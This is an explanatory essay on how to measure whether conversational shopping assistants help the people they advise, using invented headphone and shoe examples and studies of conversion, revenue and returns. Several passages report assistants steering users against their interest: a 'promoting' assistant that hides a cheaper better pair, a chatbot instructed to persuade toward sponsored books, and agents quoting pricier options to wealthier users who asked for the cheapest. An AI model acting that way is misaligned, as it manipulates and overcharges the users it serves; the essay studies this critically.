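# Measuring whether a conversational recommender helped the person it advised

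## What it means for a recommender to have helped

A conversational recommender is a computer system that talks with a person and suggests what to buy or choose. Jannach, Manzoor and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Conversational Recommender Systems*, define it as a system that recommends through a dialogue of several turns, so a voice assistant that names one restaurant and stops doesn't qualify. The dialogue matters because many people arrive without settled preferences. Someone shopping for a first smartphone may work out what they want only while looking at the options, and in a conversation they can say what they want, ask why the system picked a model, and reject it.

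The idea of a conversational recommender goes back at least to a computerised librarian that a researcher named Rich described in the late 1970s. Today's shopping assistants run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Amazon has one called Rufus, which answers product questions and suggests alternatives. Ctrip, China's largest online travel platform, has one called Wendao. In *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant*, Yan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that about 6% of the 31 million people who logged in to Ctrip during two weeks of July 2025 had tried Wendao.

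What suits the owner of a conversational recommender may not suit the person asking for advice. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, distinguish between the consumer who receives a recommendation, the provider of the item and the organisation that runs the system. That organisation may want satisfied customers who come back, which is good for the consumer too, but it may also want people to buy more. Hotels and airlines pay online travel agents different rates of commission (Liu, *TourMart*, 2026), so an agent can earn more if its assistant recommends one hotel rather than another. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models how chatbot owners combine advertising with subscriptions, and gives the example of a sponsored product comparison that favours something less suited to the user.

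The owner and the seller can also want different things. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models a shopping platform that collects commission on the products it hosts but nothing when its assistant sends a customer to an outside shop. The outside shop then gains a sale, possibly one the platform would otherwise have made.

### Benefit as a difference

To say that an assistant helped someone is to compare how things turned out with how they would have turned out otherwise. Write U_i for how well off person i ends up. Then:

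benefit to person i = U_i(with advice) − U_i(baseline)

The baseline is a stated alternative to getting the advice. In the simplest case, U is the dollar value of a product to its buyer minus the price, which economists call consumer surplus. If someone pays $60 for headphones that are worth $100 to them, their surplus is $40.

Nobody can observe the same purchase both with and without the assistant. If a shopper talks to the assistant and buys the $60 pair, we can't see what that shopper would have done without it, and we can't learn this from more data on the same purchase. We have to estimate it from other people who didn't have the assistant, preferably because they were randomly assigned not to, since people who choose to use an assistant differ from those who don't. At Ctrip, Yan and colleagues found that people who had tried the assistant spent 797 minutes logged in, against 355 for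 the rest, and made 150 searches against 67. If they also booked better trips, the reason might only be that they knew the site well.

An invented example shows both terms. Suppose 100 shoppers consider two pairs of headphones, F at $60 and P at $90. Each shopper values the two pairs equally. Either pair is worth $100 to each of the 40 people in group 1, $80 to each of the 30 in group 2, and $40 to each of the 30 in group 3.

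With no assistant, group 1 buys F and everyone else buys nothing. Group 2 makes a mistake, because F would be worth $20 more to them than it costs, but they don't realise this. A plain assistant, whose owner has no stake in which pair sells, explains what F would do for them, and they buy it. A promoting assistant, whose owner earns more on P, praises P and doesn't mention F, so groups 1 and 2 both buy P. Group 3 buys nothing in any of these situations.

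| Situation | Group 1 (40 people, value $100) | Group 2 (30 people, value $80) | Group 3 (30 people, value $40) | Buyers | Average value minus price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | F, +$40 each | nothing, $0 | nothing, $0 | 40 | $16 |
| Plain assistant | F, +$40 each | F, +$20 each | nothing, $0 | 70 | $22 |
| Promoting assistant | P, +$10 each | P, −$10 each | nothing, $0 | 70 | $1 |

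The averages include all 100 shoppers, even those who buy nothing. For the plain assistant the average is (40 × $40 + 30 × $20) ÷ 100, or $22. For the promoting assistant it is (40 × $10 − 30 × $10) ÷ 100, or $1. Compared with no assistant, the plain assistant leaves shoppers $6 better off on average, with all of the gain in group 2, and the promoting assistant leaves them $15 worse off. Both assistants sell to 70 people, compared with 40 for the shop alone, so the number of sales can't be used to tell which assistant helped.

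### Compared with what

The $6 gain and the $15 loss are both relative to having no assistant. One could instead compare the advice with ordinary search, with the same assistant without its sales incentive, or with the best option on the market. The choice of baseline can change whether the result is a gain or a loss.

In the table above, the shop with no assistant has an ordinary search box, so those two baselines are the same. They would differ if the catalogue were so large that all 100 shoppers gave up and went home when they had neither a search box nor an assistant. With a search box, group 1 would still find F.

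| Baseline | Average under the baseline | Benefit of the plain assistant | Benefit of the promoting assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant and no search | $0 | +$22 | +$1 |
| Ordinary search | $16 | +$6 | −$15 |
| Same assistant, no sales incentive | $22 | $0 | −$21 |
| Best available option | $22 | $0 | −$21 |

The promoting assistant now helps, by a dollar a head, if the alternative is going home empty-handed. It harms by every other baseline. An owner could truthfully announce that the average customer gained from it. (Even that dollar is an average of $10 gains in group 1 and $10 losses in group 2.)

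A "no assistant" baseline is hard to define because people rearrange the rest of their shopping around the tool. In 53% of Ctrip shopping trips that included both chat and hotel search, the person went back and forth between the two. Without the chat, their searching would also change. The baseline therefore has to be what the person would have done instead, not just the same session with the chat removed.

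It also matters whether one person goes without the assistant or everybody does, since sellers change their prices when assistants become common. Guo and colleagues model this effect. In their model, a platform without AI displays a high-quality product, A, beside a low-quality one, C, and some shoppers choose A. An assistant that ranks every product correctly shows the same shoppers A beside a middling product, B. A is now cheaper than it was, but next to B its extra price looks large for the extra quality, so some of them switch to B and lose more in quality than they save in money. Consumers as a whole still gain. The result is theoretical, with no data from real shoppers, and it assumes that people give too much weight to whichever attribute stands out. Still, it shows that accurate advice and an average gain are not enough to establish that a given person gained.

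Ordinary search is probably the more realistic alternative for most shoppers, though it has advertising too. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 ebook readers to pick a book, and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Among people using a search engine that moved sponsored books up the results, 22.4% picked one. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, and with a chatbot instructed to persuade, 61.2% did. The effect of persuasive chat is 38.8 percentage points measured against search and 34.4 against neutral chat. These figures measure what people chose, which is little evidence of whether they were worse off for it. A search engine without paid placement would also be a more demanding baseline.

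Comparing an assistant with and without a sales incentive isolates the incentive's effect. Liu tries this for travel by giving a simulated traveller the same package twice, once with a sales message from a model told that it sells for commission and once with a bare factual description. In 143 borderline cases, one simulated traveller accepted 7.7 percentage points more often after the sales message. The travellers are language models, so this figure can't be used as an estimate for human customers. The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the incentive, because the factual description lacks both the commission and any attempt at advice. A closer match would be a message from an assistant designed to be just as useful but with nothing to sell.

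Even an assistant with no sales incentive might not serve the person well. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, gave 13 AI agents access to the profiles and emails of invented users and asked them to recommend flights, health insurance and doctoral programmes. None of the agents had instructions to sell, but eight consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users than to poorer users who made the same requests. For Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was $198 on flights. The researchers acknowledge that a gap alone doesn't prove harm, since a richer traveller may well want a better seat. But for some agents the gap persisted even when users asked for the cheapest option, which is hard to defend. An assistant without a sales incentive is therefore a useful baseline for measuring how much the incentive harms people, but it shouldn't be treated as the standard of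 good advice.

The best available option comes closer to such a standard when it can be identified. In the headphones example, it is F for groups 1 and 2 and nothing for group 3. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) takes the harder case of a parent who needs a car with six seats for at most $20,000 and would like low running costs. A five-seater is plainly wrong, but there may be no right answer between two suitable minivans, and a request for something "large and cheap" doesn't specify how much money extra space is worth. The paper therefore defines good advice as advice that meets the firm requirements, gets the facts right and makes a defensible trade-off. No assistant can score above zero against the best available option, so this baseline measures how far an assistant's advice fell short of it. An assistant that found shoppers a decent second-best option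 would fall short every time but might still be well worth having.

The right baseline depends on who will use the evaluation. A shopper deciding whether to open the chat window needs to know how the assistant compares with search, while a regulator deciding whether to allow paid promotion in the chat needs a comparison with the same assistant without it. Readers learn little from a reported benefit if the evaluation doesn't name its baseline.

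### Time, effort and the purchase not made

Value minus price leaves out the time a conversation takes or saves. Suppose the shoppers value their time at $12 an hour, or 20 cents a minute. Group 1 buys F with or without the plain assistant, so if chatting takes them ten minutes longer than searching, the assistant leaves each of them $2 worse off. If all 100 shoppers spend those extra minutes, the average benefit falls from $6 to $4. An assistant that saves someone half an hour of reading reviews provides a $6 benefit, even if that person buys the same product. U should include effort and worry for the same reason, though they have no standard prices.

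Advice against buying also counts as help. Suppose one member of group 3, unlike the others, is about to buy F on impulse for $60, though it is worth only $40 to them. An assistant that talks them out of it produces a benefit of $20 and loses a sale. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) requires a good sales reply to name the best fit, "including no purchase if none fits". Tannenbaum works for a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers, so this concession comes from the selling side.

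The credit the assistant deserves still depends on the baseline. Telling the rest of group 3 not to buy is worth nothing to them, because they were never going to buy anything. If the assistant discouraged everybody, each person in group 2 would lose the $20 that F would have brought them.

### Whose judgement counts

So far we have treated U as a fixed number for each person, but advice can change it. Suppose Dana asks an assistant for comfortable shoes for walking to work. Without advice, she would buy walking shoes for $90. She has never wanted to run, but the assistant talks her into buying running shoes for $130 and suggests she try a beginners' group. Six months later she runs three times a week and loves it.

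In rough numbers, walking shoes are worth $120 to Dana the walker, and running shoes are worth $30. To Dana the runner, walking shoes are worth $50 and running shoes $300.

| Who judges | Running shoes, value minus price | Walking shoes, value minus price | Benefit of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana the walker | −$100 | +$30 | −$130 |
| Dana the runner | +$170 | −$40 | +$210 |

Surveying people about the shoes they ended up with would give a third answer. The benefit would be $140, the difference between a happy runner (+$170) and a contented walker (+$30), and this subtraction is correct, as are the other two.

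The law professor Cass Sunstein has long defended a test that seems to fit this question, which is whether a nudge leaves people better off by their own lights. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), Sunstein says the test works well when people already know what they want, as when a forgetful patient gets a text reminding him to take his pills. It works less well when the nudge creates the preference. His example is Mary, who is automatically enrolled in a cheap health plan, likes it and keeps it. She would also have liked and kept the expensive plan if that had been the default. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same problem in life-changing decisions, where people might be happy either way. Dana may be in Mary's position. An assistant selling bicycles might have made her an equally happy cyclist, so her enthusiasm for running doesn't show that running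 shoes were the best advice.

A second weakness of later approval is that it can depend on how the choice was presented. In a reply to Sunstein, the economist Sugden takes another of Sunstein's cases, a patient named Thomas who agrees to an operation because his doctor dwells on what he could lose by refusing. Thomas is content with the decision, but on the way to the operating theatre he might read a website that dwells on the risks, and wish he had refused. One practical check is therefore to show people the other side and see whether they still approve. Salvi and colleagues did something similar with their ebook readers, who could keep the book or take a dollar. After readers learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the search group.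 Most of those who had kept a book still kept it. Although it is easy to stay pleased with a cheap ebook, their approval was more stable than Sugden's example might suggest.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that a system that maximises people's final judgement can score higher by turning them into people who are easier to please. Maximising their initial judgement instead can hold them to wants they would have outgrown, and Dana would never have heard about the running group. They propose that advice should count as unambiguously desirable only if every version of the person prefers it to having no AI. In their notation, EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ. Here θ is a state of mind the person could come to be in, π is the rule the assistant follows, π_noop is the rule of doing nothing, and EU_θ is the expected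 total reward as someone in state θ would score it. The running shoes fail because Dana the walker scores them at −$100 and the walking shoes at +$30. A running shoe that was just as good for walking, at the same $90, would pass. The test is safe but strict, and Carroll and colleagues concede that in some cases only doing nothing passes it.

We could instead ask what Dana would want if she knew everything relevant. Many philosophers have supported this approach, but Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* argues that it is unworkable. One difficulty is that Dana can read about injuries, costs and training plans before she buys, but she has to run to find out what enjoying a run is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* entry describes extreme cases, in which an experience gives someone knowledge they could get no other way and also changes what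 they care about. Sunstein's more modest version, which looks at what well-informed people choose when they choose actively, seems usable. If walkers who have tried running mostly take it up, that is some evidence in the assistant's favour.

Someone who holds that a good life consists of pleasure, or of things such as health that are good for people whether or not they want them, may find Dana's case easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry also covers a third view, that what is good for us is getting what we want. Anyone who holds this view has to decide whether Dana's earlier or later wants matter. An evaluator is unlikely to settle that question, but can reasonably record what the person asked for before the advice, ask again some months later, and report both answers when they differ.

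Most purchases don't raise the problem. Buying a pair of headphones doesn't change who the shopper is, and the $100, $80 and $40 in the example are the amounts each shopper would settle on, whether a year after buying or with all the facts. Group 2 misjudges these fixed amounts both with no assistant and, in a different way, with the promoting one.

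## Sales and conversion as evidence of benefit

Shops commonly judge an assistant by its conversion, the share of people who buy. There is a serious argument that conversion measures benefit as well as profit, because buying is voluntary. If 30 more people in every 100 buy headphones after talking to an assistant, 30 more people decided they would rather have the headphones than the money, and they know their own needs better than any researcher does. Economists call this reasoning revealed preference, because it infers what people prefer from what they choose.

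The argument has four premises:

- Buyers know what their options are.
- A purchase expresses their own judgement, and not an impulse they would disown.
- The adviser hasn't bent that judgement.
- What they think when they buy agrees with their later experience.

### Where the argument can fail

In the headphones example, the people in group 1 buy the $90 pair, P, from the promoting assistant and gain $10 each. They would have gained $40 each from the $60 pair, F, which the assistant didn't mention. Their choice shows only that they preferred P to the other options they had in mind. Not buying can mislead us in the same way, since group 2, with no assistant, passes up a pair that would have been good for them.

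A defender of sales figures can reply that no shopper knows every option, and that people who stop looking have usually decided that more searching isn't worth their time. A recommender may also show them products they would have missed. This reply is good for a tool that adds suggestions to an ordinary shop page, but weaker for a chat that names one product and leaves out a cheaper one.

People also choose things they don't want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps. The host concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl, when the guest may have been hoping someone would take it away. In their model, a person watching a series of online videos continues on impulse after each one with probability p. Otherwise, the person decides on reflection whether to continue, and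 Kleinberg and colleagues treat the preferences behind that decision as the person's real ones.

Some invented numbers show what can happen. Suppose a viewer wants ten videos on average, and each is worth 1.5 points, compared with 1 point for whatever else the viewer could do with the time. Any further videos are worth nothing. On average, impulse adds p/(1 − p) unwanted videos, so the viewer's net gain is:

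10 × (1.5 − 1) − p/(1 − p)

With no impulse, the viewer watches ten videos and gains 5 points. If p is 0.8, the viewer watches 14 and gains only 1 point. If p is 0.9, the viewer would lose 4 points from a visit, so the thoughtful side decides not to open the app. If a platform made its videos steadily more tempting, viewing would rise by 40% and then the customer would leave.

Usage can be a poor measure of whether an intervention achieved its purpose. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which a video platform showed randomly chosen users clips of celebrities telling them to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75%. Luo and colleagues think the platform's algorithm had been showing some people too little celebrity content, and that the campaign revealed they liked it. The campaign was a success by the usual measure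 of engagement, although its aim was to get people to sleep.

People are less likely to act on impulse when shopping than when watching videos, because a purchase costs money and usually takes several steps, which gives them time to reconsider. Kleinberg and colleagues also think that some online content is safe to keep offering people, while other content tempts them to consume more than they would choose on reflection. In their model, people decide whether to visit on reflection, which suggests that coming back is better evidence of benefit than staying long or buying once.

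The premise that the adviser hasn't distorted anyone's judgement is false for group 2, who pay $90 for headphones worth $80 to them. In the ebook experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a persuasive chatbot got nearly three times as many people to pick sponsored books as a search engine did. The usual reply is that sellers lose the customers they mislead. This may protect group 2, who could notice that they overpaid, but it does little for group 1, who like their headphones and may never hear about F.

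Every purchase involves a forecast of how well the product will suit the buyer. Headphones that feel fine in the shop may hurt after an hour. People learn to make better forecasts about things they buy every week, such as coffee, but they have less chance to learn about cars or pensions. Even if some people expect too much of a product and others too little, their errors don't cancel out among buyers, because the people who expect too much are more likely to buy.

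### When revenue goes up

Even if all four premises hold, a sale only shows that the buyer thinks the product is worth at least its price. It doesn't show how much more it is worth. Revenue is a still worse guide, because the money a shop takes in is money its customers no longer have. For the 100 headphone shoppers as a group:

total benefit to shoppers = total value of what they buy − revenue

| Situation | Conversion | Revenue | Value to buyers | Value minus revenue | Average per shopper |
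|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 40% | $2,400 | $4,000 | $1,600 | $16 |
| Plain assistant | 70% | $4,200 | $6,400 | $2,200 | $22 |
| Promoting assistant | 70% | $6,300 | $6,400 | $100 | $1 |

The promoting assistant brings in 50% more revenue than the plain one, so a shop choosing between them on revenue would pick it. With either assistant, shoppers get headphones worth $6,400 to them in total. The extra $2,100 comes entirely from shoppers paying more, which leaves them $21 worse off on average than with the plain assistant.

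When the shop adds the plain assistant, revenue and benefit rise together because group 2 buys something worth having. But revenue rises without a matching rise in benefit when the extra money comes from higher prices for the same value. Finding out how often that happens in real shops takes more than one experiment.

### How assistants earn money

How an assistant makes money affects which sales its owner wants. If the owner takes a 10% commission, they earn $420 from the 100 shoppers with the plain assistant and $630 with the promoting one. Switching to the promoting assistant gains the owner $210 and loses the shoppers $2,100.

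An advertiser may pay the recommender's owner for each click or for appearing beside an answer, whether or not anyone buys. The owner then has a reason to keep people looking at sponsored products, even if they would be better off buying something quickly and leaving.

A retailer with its own assistant, such as Amazon with Rufus, earns a margin on the goods it sells and can also sell advertising. Its most profitable product is not necessarily the most expensive. If the retailer makes more on its own cheap brand than on a famous brand, it has a reason to recommend the cheap one, and some shoppers will save money.

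General-purpose assistants have moved towards these ways of earning. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT, with merchants paying a fee on completed sales. In January 2026 it announced a test of labelled advertisements and said they wouldn't influence ChatGPT's answers. Even if a company keeps such a promise, buying inside a chat removes some of the steps at which a shopper might reconsider.

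### Experiments that looked beyond the sale

Several studies have tried to find out what shoppers themselves gain from recommendations. They tested product lists on websites, not conversations, so they are indirect evidence about assistants. Wan, Kumar and Li ran a nine-week experiment in 2015 with a US seller of clothing and home goods (*How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search Products?*). A random half of visitors saw four similar products beside any item they opened, and the other half saw the same page without them. The retailer wasn't using the recommendations to push particular products, so this is a fairly clean comparison between plain recommendations and ordinary browsing.

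Across 573,665 shopping searches, people bought something 6.1% of the time with recommendations and 6.0% without. Buyers who had recommendations paid 40 cents less on average, at a shop where the typical product people looked at cost about $39. Conversion doesn't capture this saving, but it is small, and buyers only gain from it if the product isn't worse by as much.

Wan and colleagues also conclude that recommendations helped people find products that suited their tastes, but their evidence for this is weaker. The shop's software scored each pair of products, mostly by how often visitors looked at both in one session. Wan and colleagues treated a product's high score with the first product someone opened as a sign that it was valuable to that person. They then removed the effects of price and of the product's general quality, and called the remainder "fit".

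The software used the same score to choose its four recommendations, so anyone who clicked on them would end up looking at higher-scoring products, whether or not those products suited them better. Wan and colleagues recalculated the scores using only visitors who saw no recommendations, and got similar results. This addresses the worry that recommendations had inflated the scores, but it is still circular to judge the recommendations by the score used to choose them.

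Many retailers have a stake in what their customers pick. Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024), in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, studied a large online retailer that randomly gave some customers a personalised ranking of products and others the same list of bestsellers. Those with personalised rankings searched more and bought more. Donnelly and colleagues then built a model of how people search to work out what the retailer's algorithm was optimising. It gave some weight to profit, but personalised rankings still raised consumer surplus substantially. They suggest that retailers may serve their customers well to keep them. Greminger (2022) also finds that rankings designed to maximise revenue can make consumers better off, and that they benefit consumers only a little less than rankings designed for that purpose.

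These results support the reply that a seller can pursue profit without harming its customers. But both estimates come from models that infer what people value from their searches and purchases, so the estimates assume much of what the revealed-preference argument has to establish. A ranking also shows competing products and their prices, which a chat may not.

An experiment that gives two groups of customers different rankings at the same prices can't show what would happen if prices changed. *Personalization, Consumer Search, and Algorithmic Pricing* argues that personalised rankings may lead pricing software to set higher prices, because a price cut then does less to move a product up the list.

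What people do after buying is evidence that doesn't depend on a model of their preferences. In *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization*, Korganbekova and Zuber (2024) describe a two-year experiment with 9 million customers of Wayfair, a furniture retailer where Zuber works. Personalised rankings brought in more revenue than bestseller lists. Customers who saw them were also 10% less likely to return a purchase, and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. Here the sales figures and the signs of satisfaction point the same way. (Someone who buys a second lamp may love the first one or may be replacing it, so repeat purchases aren't proof either.)

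Zhu, He and Hu (2023), in *The Effect of Product Recommendations on Online Investor Behaviors*, found that recommendations on a mutual fund platform increased sales, but people who bought recommended funds did worse than people who bought other funds. When investors opened a fund's page, the platform displayed the five funds of the same type with the highest returns over the past year, although past returns are a poor guide to future ones. The fifth and sixth funds were often much alike, but only the fifth was recommended. The researchers used this cut-off to compare funds ranked third to fifth with funds ranked sixth to eighth, in the records of 12,441 investors from 2015 and 2016. Being recommended raised a fund's purchases by 5.6%.

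Zhu and colleagues put the difference at only 0.89 basis points, a loss of about 9 cents on every $1,000 invested. They emphasise the harm to investors with low incomes, little education and more debt. This group responded most to recommendations, buying 4.1% more of the recommended funds, and was the only one with a statistically significant loss. But its estimated loss was 1.13 basis points, against 1.11 for the middle group, which had far fewer purchases in the data. This isn't good evidence that the poorest investors did worse than those in the middle.

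Investors who bought a recommended fund had considered about as many funds as other buyers, but had spent roughly a minute less on each. Some of that time saving may be welcome, but it also means that their purchases reflected less of their own judgement and so are weaker evidence that the recommendations helped them.

### Following shoppers after the chat

Researchers have begun to track what people do after asking an assistant what to buy. In *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*, Kaiser and Schulze examined records from 973 online shops between August 2024 and July 2025, when ChatGPT's shopping links were unpaid. The shops could tell which visits came from a link in ChatGPT, and about 1% of those visits ended in a purchase (50,251 purchases from 4.9 million visits).

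Kaiser and Schulze estimate that, in the last six months of the data, visitors from unpaid search results were 13% more likely to buy than visitors from ChatGPT, while visitors from paid social media were 53% less likely to buy than those from ChatGPT. These estimates adjust for differences between shops, devices and months.

The figures don't show that search engines help shoppers more than ChatGPT does, because they leave out everyone who asked ChatGPT for advice and didn't click a link, including anyone who learned that they didn't need the product. The people who clicked may also have been at an earlier stage of shopping than those who arrived from search. Over the year, ChatGPT visitors became more likely to buy but tended to spend less per order. The lower spending could mean that shoppers got better deals or just that they bought less, and the records don't show which.

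These records also miss most of an assistant's influence, because they credit each sale to the last link the customer clicked. If someone reads ChatGPT's answer, closes the chat and types the product's name into Google, Google gets the credit. In *Straight to the Product*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) followed volunteers who shared both their web browsing and their conversations with five assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini. When an assistant had recommended one of 20 large retailers, 89% of the visits to that retailer over the next day showed no sign of the assistant's link, and 54% followed a web search.

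Iannelli and Ai propose a measure called product follow-through. When an assistant names a particular product and a shop that sells it, they check whether the person opens the product's page there within a day, and they report the percentage of answers for which this happens. Among people who hadn't visited the shop in the past week, it was 2.07%, compared with 0.02% for the same people in earlier weeks. On days when these people opened any product page at the shop, 44% looked at a product from their own answer. When the researchers substituted a similar answer given to someone else, this fell to 1.5%.

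This is strong evidence that people go and look at what an assistant names, but Iannelli and Ai didn't assign the answers at random, so some people may already have been leaning towards the product. Both work for Scrunch AI, which treats the size of its panel as commercially sensitive, and this makes the results harder for outsiders to assess.

Their earlier paper, *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026), studies brand recommendations. When an assistant recommended a brand to people who had shown no recent interest in it, the share who searched for it within a week rose from 2.9% to 7.2%, and the share who visited a retailer's page for it rose from 0.8% to 1.8%. Brands of the same kind that the answer didn't mention gained much less. Neither paper has data on purchases.

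Purchase records would fill that gap, but follow-through still wouldn't measure benefit. In the headphones example, the plain assistant sends 70 people to F and the promoting assistant sends 70 people to P, so both would get the same score. The browsing data give slightly more reason to think shoppers know their options. After an assistant's recommendation, people looked at two or more products in 31% of their visits to the shop, compared with 26% of their other visits, so at least some of them were still comparing.

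Iannelli and Ai suggest an experiment in which an assistant randomly chooses which of several suitable products to recommend. With order data from the shops, this would show how many sales the recommendation caused. Researchers would still have to check whether the purchases benefited the buyers, starting with how many of the products they returned.

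## Return rates

Returns are better evidence than sales of what people think of a product, because people decide whether to return something after they have seen it. But a return rate also depends on how the shop counts returns, who buys, and how much trouble it is to send something back.

### Returns as a share of what?

Suppose a shop offers its assistant to 20 people and two of them buy something. Ann places nine orders and sends one back. Ben places one order and keeps it. The shop could report any of these figures:

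| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per order | 1 of 10 orders | 10% |
| Per buyer, counting anyone who returned something | 1 of 2 buyers | 50% |
| Per buyer, averaging each buyer's own rate | (11.1% + 0%) ÷ 2 | 5.6% |
| Per person assigned to the assistant | 1 return ÷ 20 people | 5 per 100 people |

"Return rate" by itself usually means the rate per order. The rate per person assigned also includes the 18 people who bought nothing.

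The share of buyers who return something can be high just because each buyer makes several purchases. Silberstein (2026), in *AI recommendations are leading to returns*, reports a survey by Blue Yonder, which sells software to retailers. Nearly a quarter of Americans had bought something on an AI's recommendation, and 46% of those buyers had returned an item in the past year. The survey had no comparison group, but retailers surveyed for the National Retail Federation's *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025) expected customers to send back 19.3% of online sales. At that rate, someone who buys three things has a 47% chance of returning at least one, so the 46% figure is no reason to think that AI recommendations cause returns.

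Among people who returned an AI-recommended product, 36% said it differed from its description and 23% said it was the wrong size or fit. For returns in general, size or fit was the most common reason, at 42%. The difference may mean that assistants describe products badly, or that people use them less often to shop for clothes.

### When the assistant changes who buys

Now imagine that a shop randomly gives an assistant to 1,000 shoppers and withholds it from another 1,000.

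| | No assistant | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 60 | 73 |
| Returned orders | 6 | 7 |
| Kept orders | 54 | 66 |
| Return rate per order | 10% | 9.6% |
| Returned orders per 1,000 people assigned | 6 | 7 |

The return rate fell, but the shop received more returned parcels. The assistant may have helped, since 12 more people kept what they bought, but it may also have made some people's choices worse.

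Random assignment makes the two groups of 1,000 comparable, but not the 60 buyers in one and the 73 in the other, because the assistant affected who became a buyer. Suppose that each buyer places one order and that the assistant puts nobody off buying. Then about 60 of the 73 would have bought something anyway, and 13 are new buyers, but the shop can't tell which are which. If all seven returns came from new buyers, returns among the other 60 fell from six to none. If no returns came from new buyers, the other 60 returned seven orders, and their rate rose from 10% to 11.7%. The shop therefore can't tell from these data whether the assistant greatly improved the choices of the people who would have bought anyway or made them slightly worse.

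The return rate can also rise when an assistant helps. If new buyers had returned three of their 13 orders and everyone else had behaved as before, the rate would have been 9 in 73, or 12.3%, even though ten more people would have had something they wanted to keep.

There is a limit to how far new buyers can pull the rate down. If the number of buyers grows by a fraction g, and the new ones return nothing, the rate falls by:

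g ÷ (1 + g)

In the example, g is 13/60, so new buyers alone could lower the return rate by at most 17.8%, from 10% to 8.2%. If an assistant adds just 1% more buyers, those buyers can lower the rate by at most about 1%, so a much larger fall needs another explanation.

Some groups of customers return more than others. In the National Retail Federation's survey, people aged 18 to 30 reported returning 7.7 of about 30 online purchases in a year (25%), while baby boomers returned 4.8 of about 33 (15%). An assistant that appealed mainly to younger people would raise a shop's return rate even if its advice was equally good for everyone.

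An evaluation should report kept orders and returned orders per person assigned, as well as the share of orders returned. Random assignment allows a fair comparison of the two counts between groups, but the counts don't measure how much a kept order is worth to the person who bought it.

### When people send things back

A simple model helps with that last question. Suppose that buyers find out what a product is worth to them once it arrives, and that they get a full refund if they return it. They send it back when:

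price − value > trouble of returning

The trouble includes any postage or fee, the time it takes to pack the parcel and queue, and the annoyance.

In the headphones example, the promoting assistant sells P for $90 to group 1 (40 people who value it at $100) and group 2 (30 people who value it at $80). If returning P involves trouble equivalent to a $15 loss, nobody returns it, because group 2 loses only $10 by keeping it. If the trouble is equivalent to a $5 loss, group 2 returns P, and the return rate is 43% (30 of 70). Group 1 keeps P however easy it is to return, because it is worth more to them than they paid.

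Suppose, though, that a friend tells all 70 buyers about F, the $60 pair, after their headphones arrive. If swapping is $5 of trouble, everybody swaps. Each buyer in group 1 ends up with $35 ($40 from F, minus the $5 of trouble), and each buyer in group 2 with $15.

| Situation | Group 1 | Group 2 | Return rate | Average benefit net of price and trouble, per shopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain assistant | keeps F, +$40 | keeps F, +$20 | 0% | $22 |
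| Promoting assistant, $15 trouble | keeps P, +$10 | keeps P, −$10 | 0% | $1 |
| Promoting assistant, $5 trouble | keeps P, +$10 | returns P, −$5 | 43% | $2.50 |
| Promoting assistant, $5 trouble, buyers learn about F | swaps P for F, +$35 | swaps P for F, +$15 | 100% | $18.50 |

The best and worst results for shoppers both have a return rate of zero, and the second-best has a rate of 100%. Easy returns partly protect group 2, but when the trouble of making a return amounts to $5, the promoting assistant still leaves shoppers $13.50 worse off on average than no assistant.

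Return rates can reveal that an assistant leads people to expect too much of a product, provided that returning it is easy. They are much less likely to reveal that an assistant recommended a decent product without mentioning a better deal. Returns depend on what buyers know. For example, some people whom a chatbot had persuaded to choose an ebook gave it up only after learning which books were sponsored.

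### A chatbot for questions before buying

The most detailed evidence on assistants and returns comes from *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which covers seven experiments that a large cross-border shopping platform ran between September 2023 and June 2024. One of the researchers worked for the platform at the time, and two were consultants to it. Each experiment added generative AI to a different part of the business, and only one tested an assistant that talked with shoppers before they bought.

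That experiment covered 44,614 people who contacted customer service with a question about one of the platform's own products. The platform randomly assigned about two-thirds of them to a chatbot, which could answer in any language at any hour. The rest got an automatic message that no customer service was available. The platform normally sent this message because it kept its human agents for people who had already bought something.

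The chatbot raised sales by 16.3%, or 27 cents for each person who asked a question. The share of people who bought something rose by 21.7%, from about 6% to just over 7%, while the amount each buyer spent didn't change significantly.

Fang and colleagues counted the orders that buyers returned within a year. Among the 3,076 buyers, the return rate was 2.1% higher in relative terms with the chatbot, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude there is no evidence that the sales gains came at the expense of customers' satisfaction.

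That is accurate, but the estimate is too imprecise to be very reassuring. Its margin of error runs from a 9% fall in the return rate to a 13% rise. The rate also covers only buyers, and the chatbot changed who bought. Its effect on sales appears to have been larger among people who had spent less on the platform in the previous month, and they may return things more or less often than regular customers.

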